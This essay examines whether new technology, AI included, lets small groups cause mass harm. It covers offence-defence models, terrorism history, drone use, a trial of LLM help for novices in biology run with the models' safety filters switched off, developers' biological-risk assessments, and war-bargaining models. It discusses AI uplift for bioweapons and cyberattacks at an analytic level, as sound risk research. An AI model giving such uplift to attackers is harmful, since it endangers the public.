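If 100 million people are able to mount an attack and one in a million of them is willing, defences would have to cut the success rate from 50 per cent to 0.005 per cent to restore the original 0.005 successful attacks a year. A vaccine that prevents most of the deaths would also help, so defences would not have to rely entirely on blocking attacks.

Whether defences could improve that much depends on the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, analyse what happens to this balance as both sides invest more. They use a *contest success function*, a formula for an attacker's expected success given each side's investment. The balance can be measured by how much the attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success, or by how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio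 of investments. They find that either measure can change even when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion.

One of their models concerns software flaws. A system contains *N* flaws, which the attacker and the defender search for independently. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, and neither exceeds *N*, then:

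usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

For a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both do little searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both helps the attacker. As they search more, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, and further searching helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

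Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can concentrate its forces on a weak point in the defender's line, but large enough armies leave the defender with no weak points. France's Maginot Line, for instance, did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan exploited the gap. They think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have favoured France, because cost was one reason the line stopped short.

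Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe from attack.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Defending a ship against missiles probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. Suppose each attacking missile faces one interceptor with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. On average, one missile gets through out of ten, and 100 get through out of 1,000, so growth on both sides helps the attacker at every scale.

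Garfinkel and Dafoe leave terrorism and attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest how the two might differ. A state can't guard every crowd, so defenders of public places may never reach the point where more investment favours them. Vaccines and clean indoor air could protect people wherever a disease was released, so full coverage is more plausible, though it would be slow and expensive.

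The software model gives reason for optimism about AI in the long run, especially if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools. They will then tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. The second assumption fails when users are slow to install a fix, because attackers can build a working attack from the published fix, as has been shown with Firefox.

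Speed could even help here. If attackers' and defenders' capabilities grew equally fast, a burst of progress would shorten the period that favours attackers.

### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper when it first circulated in 2018, in a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He accepts that Bostrom does not claim the world is already vulnerable, but objects that many people in technology do think so, and say that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

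In support, he quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found that it rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

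This is a good objection to anyone who says the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a single invention could create the danger without any prior trend. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of the largest bombs up to 1944. But Bostrom's defenders cannot then use history as evidence for the first premise. They need direct evidence that a particular technology gives small groups *uplift* in the steps at which they now fail.

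Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. Strong government could lead to unlikely disasters too, and he doubts that anyone can reliably weigh these against the unlikely disasters it might prevent. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of strong government, partly because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that scholars should look for new downsides as well as new benefits. Bostrom answers only in part, saying that his argument is one consideration among several and cannot settle policy by itself.

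### Does the hypothesis license mass surveillance?

Critics object that Bostrom's hypothesis gives governments an excuse to watch everyone. They add that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent mass harm, because vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could counter an engineered disease without it, and a government with total surveillance might create such diseases itself.

A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance is necessary only if a biological invention is so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions of people. The commenter is right that the claim is conditional. Bostrom holds that the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. He also acknowledges that surveillance could help despots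 protect themselves from rebellion.

But Bostrom's claim is broader than the commenter suggests. He writes that a *general* capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require constant worldwide surveillance. A vaccine might remove one vulnerability, but it wouldn't protect against easily made nuclear weapons, which may have no technological defence. The dispute therefore depends on whether every easily made weapon will have an affordable defence. Someone who expects this has a reason to reject both the hypothesis about small groups and the surveillance.

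Even an accurate surveillance system might flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters, and that a system catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter. To meet even that standard, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

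## What small groups have done with new technology

Bostrom's thought experiment involves an imaginary weapon, but small groups have used new technology to kill people for about 150 years. Their successes and failures are the best available test of whether it gives such groups the power to cause mass harm.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, collected data on terrorists' choice of weapons since the 1860s for her book *Power to the People* (2020). She distinguishes "closed" from "open" technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, she explains in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, scientific or military elites can limit access to a technology because it is expensive, difficult to develop and secret. Nuclear weapons are her main example. In an open revolution, inventions spread through ordinary trade, and hobbyists help improve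 them. She classes both dynamite and today's digital technology as open. She argues that digital tools let small groups mobilise supporters, strike at a distance and coordinate complex systems, which once took a national army.

Cronin also finds that insurgents have usually adapted common inventions in unexpected ways rather than using the newest ones. According to a review by Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, she thinks they look for weapons that are cheap, simple, effective, and easy to obtain, carry and hide. If so, a technology becomes most dangerous when it becomes common, which may be years after its invention.

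Dynamite fits this account well. Civil engineers needed it, so factories opened around the world, and bombings followed nearby. Hammes reports that most of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives plant. A second review, Stiles (2023), *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives a distance of 200 miles for most attacks in Europe. Factories also tended to be near industrial cities, where many radicals lived, so easy supply may explain only part of the pattern.

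The bombers killed Tsar Alexander II of Russia in 1881. Their deadliest attack in the United States, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 30 people according to Hammes and 40 according to Stiles. The 1,291 bombings, part of a wave of violence that Cronin dates from 1867 to 1934, killed far fewer than the roughly 52,000 people who would have died if each had killed 40, because many of the bombs were meant for a single ruler or official. Direct deaths are an incomplete measure of the damage an attack can do. In June 1914 a young nationalist with a pistol killed the heir to the Austrian throne and his wife, and the governments of Europe responded with a war that killed millions.

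Successful bombings also drew more people to anarchism, which led to more bombings. This supports Bostrom's expectation that one attack would give other people the idea.

European governments responded by regulating explosives and sharing police intelligence across borders. Hammes credits regulation with reducing the bombings and notes that the United States, which did not regulate, continued to suffer them until it dealt with the grievances behind them. Europe changed in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Governments took decades to adapt, a delay they could withstand because each bomb killed few people.

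The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 rifle in 1949, and Cronin classes its invention as closed. States themselves then turned it into an open technology when Soviet allies, Egypt and China built factories for it and the rifles reached legal and illegal markets around the world. Insurgents with AK-47s could often match government troops in a close fight.

Stiles gives an estimate that the AK-47 and its variants kill a quarter of a million people a year, including those killed by armies and criminal gangs. That is about 23 times the number of terrorism deaths in the worst year since 2007. A weapon that kills a few people at a time can therefore do enormous harm once it is widespread. But at that rate, killing the 1.2 billion people in Bostrom's threshold would take 4,800 years, so neither dynamite nor the AK-47 came close to the kind of power that worries him.

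### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and 11 September

Three later cases involved people who had, or tried to acquire, the means to kill far more people at once.

| Case | Resources | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994 and 1995 | A rich cult with its own scientists | 8 in Matsumoto, 13 in Tokyo |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One specialist with access to a US government laboratory | 5 |
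| 11 September 2001 | 19 hijackers and about $400,000 to $500,000 | Nearly 3,000 |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, worked on both chemical and biological weapons. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, and another 6,226 reported injuries to the police, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. The cult also tried to use biological agents ten times, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, but none of the attempts worked.

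Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used insiders' accounts in *Aum Shinrikyo* to explain the difference. They conclude, in the summary that Wittes (2011) reproduced in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for a terrorist group, and that Aum struggled to spread either kind. A few leaders did most of the work themselves, which kept the programme secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The cult's hierarchy also gave money and authority to some people with poor judgement. Yet its members carried on through accidents and repeated failures, and Danzig and colleagues read such failures as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed.

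The FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher, who died before prosecutors could charge him, sent the anthrax letters. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the letters as the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, and says that the attacker stole the material from the laboratory where he worked. His training, equipment and pathogen therefore all came from a government.

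In the deadliest of the three attacks, the hijackers of 11 September used existing technology, ordinary airliners, in a way that nobody had used it before. The official American inquiry estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The hijackers succeeded largely through surprise, but passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back that same morning. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors over the following months. The adaptation lag can be very short when people recognise the threat and already have the means to resist it.

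### Knowledge, organisation and intent

Scholars who doubt that terrorists can make biological weapons emphasise *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people acquire by doing and cannot easily learn from a text. According to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of these scholars and a member of the university, argues that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily become weapons expertise. She expects AI and other new tools to create problems that need their own expertise.

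Ouagrham-Gormley gives organisation as much weight as skill. She argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that management and the social environment can decide whether a programme succeeds, and that secrecy hurts a programme because it stops people from sharing what they know. The cult Aum Shinrikyo is an example. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes its engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leaders. An AI system could answer the members' technical questions, but it could not easily make their leaders take the advice.

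Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for protection. They claim that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, Aum probably failed more because of its own problems than because the task was difficult.

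The cases also help to distinguish groups that lacked the ability to kill many people from those that lacked the will. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* quotes a 2022 estimate that bioterrorism makes up about 0.02 per cent of terrorist attacks. Some of those attackers were not trying to kill anyone. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in the United States, gave 751 people food poisoning to make them ill for a short time, and nobody died. Aum wanted mass death and tried repeatedly to cause it, so what it lacked was ability. The anthrax case weakens the hope that people with the training to do great harm will hold back because they have too much to lose.

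Police pressure also limited Aum. The Japanese police had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. Even so, Danzig and colleagues found that occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, badly disrupted the cult's work.

Lone attackers are harder to stop than programmes that need premises, staff and time. In Western countries between 2022 and 2025, security services foiled 68 per cent of terrorist plots that involved only adults and 97 per cent of those involving a minor, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). People acting alone were three times as likely to carry out their attack as groups of two or more. Foiling plots at these rates would not be nearly enough if many more people became able to attack. So far, the people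 who are hardest to catch have also had the fewest resources, but a tool that replaced colleagues and laboratories could change that.

### Whether the deadliest attacks have become deadlier

If new technology were steadily empowering small groups, their worst attacks should kill more people over time, but recent figures show no such rise. Terrorism deaths worldwide peaked at 10,882 in 2015, and the Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 in 2025, the lowest total since its series began in 2007. According to ReliefWeb's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), the deadliest single attack killed over 1,100 people in 2023, 237 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. The 2023 attack was carried out by Hamas in Israel. Hamas governed a territory and had thousands of fighters, so it is a doubtful example of a small group.

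These totals depend heavily on a few wars. Deaths in Iraq have fallen by 99 per cent since 2007, while the share of deaths in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, has risen from under 1 per cent of the world total to more than half.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a longer record to ask how surprising the attacks of 11 September were. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, left out the attack on New York, and fitted curves to the attacks that killed ten or more people. One of these curves was a *power law*, in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. With their central estimate:

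chance that an attack kills at least *x* people ∝ 1 ÷ x^1.4

On the fitted curve, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. Any one deadly attack had about a one in 37,000 chance of killing as many people as died in New York. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one attack that deadly was 30 per cent. Other curves fitted the data about as well and gave estimates from 11 to 35 per cent. The highest estimate had a 90 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 67 per cent.

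The attack on New York was therefore unusual but within the range that earlier terrorism implied. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) had reached a similar conclusion, that large and small attacks follow a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard also found no trend in severity. The number of deadly attacks rose about 20-fold between 1999 and 2006, mostly because of Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed ten or more people stayed at roughly 8 per cent. The chance of a very deadly attack therefore rose with the number of attacks.

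This supports Hanson's complaint that nobody had shown him a rising trend. However, the record provides little evidence about attacks far larger than any that have happened. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism stayed at its 2007 level. None happened, but all their forecasts had put the chance below 50 per cent, so this barely helps to choose between them.

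The problem is worse for an attack that kills a million people. No small group has carried one out since 1945. If such attacks came at random about once every 27 years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 81 years, so the record is strong evidence only against higher rates. A recent change in the rate would also take a long time to show up. If AI had tripled the rate in 2023, from one attack in 300 years to one in 100, the chance of three years without an attack would have fallen only from 99 to 97 per cent.

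At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law predicts an attack that kills a million people about once every 70,000 years. This extrapolation assumes that such an attack would arise in the same way as the bombings and shootings that make up nearly all the data, which would not be true of a disease that spreads from person to person. Clauset and Woodard assume that the underlying process stays the same, but say that this is unlikely to hold in the long term. One has to examine a new technology directly to judge whether it changes that process.

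### Cheap drones

Drones are the clearest current case of small groups gaining a capability that once belonged to states. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. Many of the groups convert drones that anyone can buy, as Cronin's theory would predict.

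The attacks have spread quickly in several regions:

- In Colombia, The Guardian reports a rise from 38 attacks in 2024 to 149 in 2025. The country's defence ministry counts 61 and 333.
- In Africa, ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 attacks by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before.
- In Mexico, researchers attributed 221 incidents with armed drones between 2021 and 2025 to cartels and other criminal groups, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

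More than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Even the official Colombian total is small compared with the number there.

These groups have gained more military reach than killing power. Only 27 of the 221 Mexican incidents killed anyone, and the total was 77 deaths. Hammes describes a day when the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. Pinning down an army may be worth more to an insurgent group than a high death toll, and can help it take territory. Terrorism deaths fell by 28 per cent in 2025 even as more groups acquired drones.

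These groups also took time to become capable, even with cheap equipment. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) examined 245 strikes by four armed groups in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Nigeria, including one by a swarm of 25 drones. They conclude that what a group can do in a strike reflects months to years of preparation. Goxho (2026) claims that Ukrainian specialists are training one of the four, a rebel movement in northern Mali, to fight Russian forces there.

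State support matters even more in Sudan, where drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The army got its drones from foreign governments, and its paramilitary opponent got them through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Both are large armed forces with foreign supplies, so these deaths should not count as evidence about small groups.

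### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Researchers have a harder time observing whether AI helps small groups make biological weapons, because they cannot wait for attacks and count them. The most direct evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus itself was harmless.

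The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI helped or hindered. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), though chance could plausibly explain that gap too. They also generally got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

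After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of participants to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

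Small gains could matter more over a long chain of steps. If AI made each of ten independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain would be about 29 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. The model's estimate was that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete all three central tasks, possibly because the same able people tended to pass all three.

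The trial is strong evidence against the claim that access to a mid-2025 chatbot was enough to turn most beginners into competent virologists. Nothing in it resembles the huge increase in capable attackers that Bostrom fears. But five beginners with no AI and no teacher completed the central tasks in eight weeks, which implies that the skills are not out of reach for everyone. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, though, and Hong and colleagues did not require them to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of this in secret.

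The models are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) studied the participants' conversations with the AI systems and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill only partly explains the poor results. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. In theory that removes one obstacle, but only another trial could show how many more beginners would succeed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching.

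### What developers report

AI companies publish their own assessments of a new model's abilities and risks in documents called *system cards*. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary of the company's policy in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon and the help a model could give to a well-resourced team.

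In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it has not crossed CB-2, which it calls "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reaches the same verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons.

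The CB-1 verdict bears directly on small groups and is more worrying than the laboratory trial. Both can be right, because the newer models are better and a company may apply safeguards before it has proof that a model is dangerous. But a system card rests on tests of the model and experts' opinions, so it cannot show how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory. As of July 2025, only Anthropic, of seven leading developers, had published a trial of how much its model helped people work towards biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That trial compared groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan, so it measured planning rather than laboratory work.

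Anthropic is also judging its own product. In an outside review of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR reports that Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need, and concluded that it could not. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026.

Reports of actual misuse also involve people with training. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users sought help with research that could support biological weapons. The users were all researchers outside the United States, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *AI让生物武器更易研发*. The Romanian news site Digi24, in *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, adds that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests do not prove that anyone planned an attack.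 It quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI amplifies existing expertise in such work.

These cases fit Sandberg and Nelson's view that powerful actors are the more likely attackers for now. But they are weak evidence about how many beginners are trying, because a company finds only the cases its monitoring detects. In India, police investigated a doctor and others who allegedly used chatbots to look for information about a poison. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

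### Cyberattacks by small groups and by states

Better software should help small groups more directly with computer attacks, which need no laboratory. Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests of skills such as turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic controls access to Mythos 5, but the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Almost any criminal could have afforded the Firefox attacks.

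Such tests show what a model can do when someone skilled sets it up. They support the claim that small groups are gaining the ability to steal and disrupt by computer. They do not show that these groups can cause mass deaths that way, because breaking into a simulated network is very different from killing people through a real one.

Many accounts of AI-enabled hacking cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

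If that attribution is correct, the campaign is evidence that AI helps states spy with fewer staff. It is only indirect evidence about small groups, which might save the same labour but would lack a government's intelligence, money and protection from arrest. A criminal gang that ran a similar campaign without state help would be much better evidence that AI had enabled small groups to match states at spying.

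## Why a fast shift in power can lead to war

Dynamite and drones became dangerous as they spread to many people. Between states, a new technology can be dangerous even if only one government has it, because a rival may decide to fight before the balance of power shifts too far. In political scientists' mathematical models, whether that decision is rational depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size.

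### The puzzle of costly wars

Wars destroy lives and property, so two governments about to fight could both do better by agreeing on roughly the result they expect from the war instead of fighting it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war must therefore show what prevents such a deal, as well as what a state might gain by fighting.

In Fearon's example, two players can share $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose one state has a chance *p* of winning a war, and by fighting it would lose the equivalent of a share *a* of the stake and its rival a share *b*. Both then prefer peace if the first state receives a share between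 *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*.

The range exists even when the stake is indivisible. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. The difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result.

Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational governments might still fight. One is private information. If each player in the example is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. New weapons plausibly make this problem worse, because nobody has seen them used in war.

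The other explanation is a commitment problem, which can cause war even if both governments agree exactly on who is stronger now and who will be stronger later.

### Why a promise of restraint fails

A state whose power is growing has a strong reason to avoid war while it is still weak. It could promise its rival a generous share of whatever they are disputing, now and in the future. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the rival will give in because fighting would then be worse than conceding. Both governments can foresee this, and no court or police force can make the rising state keep its promise.

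In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. It also does not have to think its rival is unusually greedy, since almost any government would use a stronger position to get better terms.

The declining state also struggles to commit to its future actions. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its rival would gain nothing by demanding more, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. But that threat is hard to believe, because when the time came, the declining state would do better to give in than to fight.

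### When the declining state attacks

Fearon's model makes this precise. Two states dispute a stake, such as a territory, that produces a benefit in every period. The rising state demands a share each period, and the declining state either accepts or fights. A war gives the winner the whole stake permanently. The model uses four quantities:

- *q₁* is the rising state's chance of winning a war now.
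- *q₂* is its chance of winning from the next period onwards.
- *δ* is the weight that governments put on the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit today.
- *c* is the declining state's one-off cost of war, measured in periods of the whole stake.

Owning the whole stake for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ) periods. The condition for an attack then follows in four steps.

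1. Fighting now is worth (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − δ) − c to the declining state.
2. If it waits, the rising state will demand as much as it can next period without provoking a war. The declining state will be left with what fighting would then be worth, (1 − q₂) ÷ (1 − δ) − c.
3. The most the rising state can offer in the meantime is the whole stake for the current period, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ × [(1 − q₂) ÷ (1 − δ) − c].
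4. The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than that. The comparison simplifies to:

δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, so permanently holding the whole stake is worth ten periods, and the declining state would lose the equivalent of three periods by fighting a war. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 in one period, the left side is 0.54 − 0.4 = 0.14 and the right side is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The declining state therefore attacks, because fighting now is worth 6 − 3 = 3 periods to it, compared with at most 1.9 for waiting.

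Both states would do better with a lasting split than with this war. If the rising state also loses three periods' worth of benefits, it expects only 4 − 3 = 1 from fighting. A permanent split of 65 to 35 in its favour would give it 6.5 and the declining state 3.5. But from the next period the rising state could cut its rival's share from 35 per cent to 10 per cent, and the rival would accept.

Suppose that the same rise, from 0.4 to 0.6, takes ten steps of 0.02. The left side is 0.9 × 0.42 − 0.4 = −0.022 at the first step and 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.58 = −0.04 at the last. It stays below 0.03 at every step, so the declining state never attacks. Its share of the stake falls from 48 per cent in the first period to 30 per cent in the tenth, and then to 10 per cent. It ends up as weak as it does when the rise takes one step, but the rising state has ten periods to compensate it instead of one.

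### How fast is too fast

Rearranging the inequality gives the largest rise in one period that does not lead to war:

largest safe rise = (1 − δ) × [q₁ + c(1 − δ)] ÷ δ

In the example this is about 0.078. Three equal steps would therefore keep the peace, but two would not.

The limit depends heavily on how much governments care about the future. If δ is 0.99 and war still costs 30 per cent of the stake's total value, the largest safe rise from 0.4 falls to about 0.007 per period, so steps of 0.02 would be too fast. More frequent negotiations would not solve the problem, because if the two governments split one period into ten shorter rounds, the rising state could hand over only about a tenth as much in each.

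The losses from a war can also be too large for even a fast shift to justify attacking. In the original example, the declining state would not attack if it expected to lose more than five periods' worth of the stake, or half of everything the stake will ever be worth. A government that expects nuclear retaliation may face losses this large. (The inequality applies only to losses of up to four periods' worth, because beyond that the rising state would demand the whole stake and could not ask for more.)

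### Who sets the terms

Fearon's result also depends on who makes the demands. His rising state names its price in every period, so it keeps everything that the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, discusses a model in which the declining state makes the offers. It then has to give its rival only as much as the rival could get by fighting. If *k* is the rising state's cost of war, the declining state attacks when:

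δq₂ − q₁ > (1 − δ) × (c + δk)

This condition is much harder to meet. The table applies both tests to the same jump from 0.4 to 0.6, with δ at 0.9.

| Cost of war to each side, in periods | Rising state sets the terms | Declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Attack | Attack |
| 3 | Attack | No attack |
| 6 | No attack | No attack |

If war costs three periods and the declining state sets the terms, the right side is 0.57. Even a jump to certain victory would raise the left side only to 0.5. Real negotiations probably fall between the two cases, so a fast shift does not make war inevitable.

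Powell's more general result holds regardless of who sets the terms. The *bargaining surplus* is the total available to both sides minus the sum of what each could secure by force. It is what they save by staying at peace. If the amount one side can secure by force rises by more than this surplus from one period to the next, no peaceful deal can satisfy both. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. For example, a weak government may be unable to buy off rebels who expect it to recover and break its promises.

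Fearon doubts that differences in economic growth shift military power quickly enough to cause wars this way, though he says that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to find. A technological breakthrough could shift power faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

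### Wars without a fast shift

Powell's condition compares power in one period with power in the next. Colin Krainin argues in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, because a declining state looks more than one period ahead.

Suppose that δ is 0.99, so the whole stake is worth 100 periods of benefits, and that war costs each side five periods' worth. The rising state's chance of winning grows by 0.02 each period, from 0.3 to 0.7 over 20 periods. It could expect 25 from fighting now and 27 from fighting next period, which is worth 26.7 today. That rise of 1.7 is less than the ten that peace saves the two sides, so Powell's comparison gives no reason to expect war.

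But after 20 periods, the rising state could secure 65, which is worth about 53 today. No matter how much it concedes before then, it cannot credibly leave its rival more than the remaining 47. Fighting now is worth 70 − 5 = 65 to the declining state, so it attacks.

A slow shift in power can therefore also lead to preventive war if governments are patient and the shift lasts long enough. Slowing a technology down would make war less likely only if the slower shift also ended sooner, or if leaders cared little about the distant future. Leaders who expect to leave office in a few years may well care little about it, but an autocrat who hopes to pass power to his children may not.

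Powell describes two other routes to war that need no shift in power between states. First, deterring a rival indefinitely may cost more than trying to eliminate it, a possibility that President Eisenhower raised about the Soviet Union in 1953. Second, power can shift within a country. A ruling faction that expects victory to keep it in office may choose a war that harms the country as a whole, because its domestic opponents cannot promise to treat it well if it loses power.

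### The advantage of striking first

The models so far concern preventive war. Fearon illustrates the purest case of pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the betrayal.

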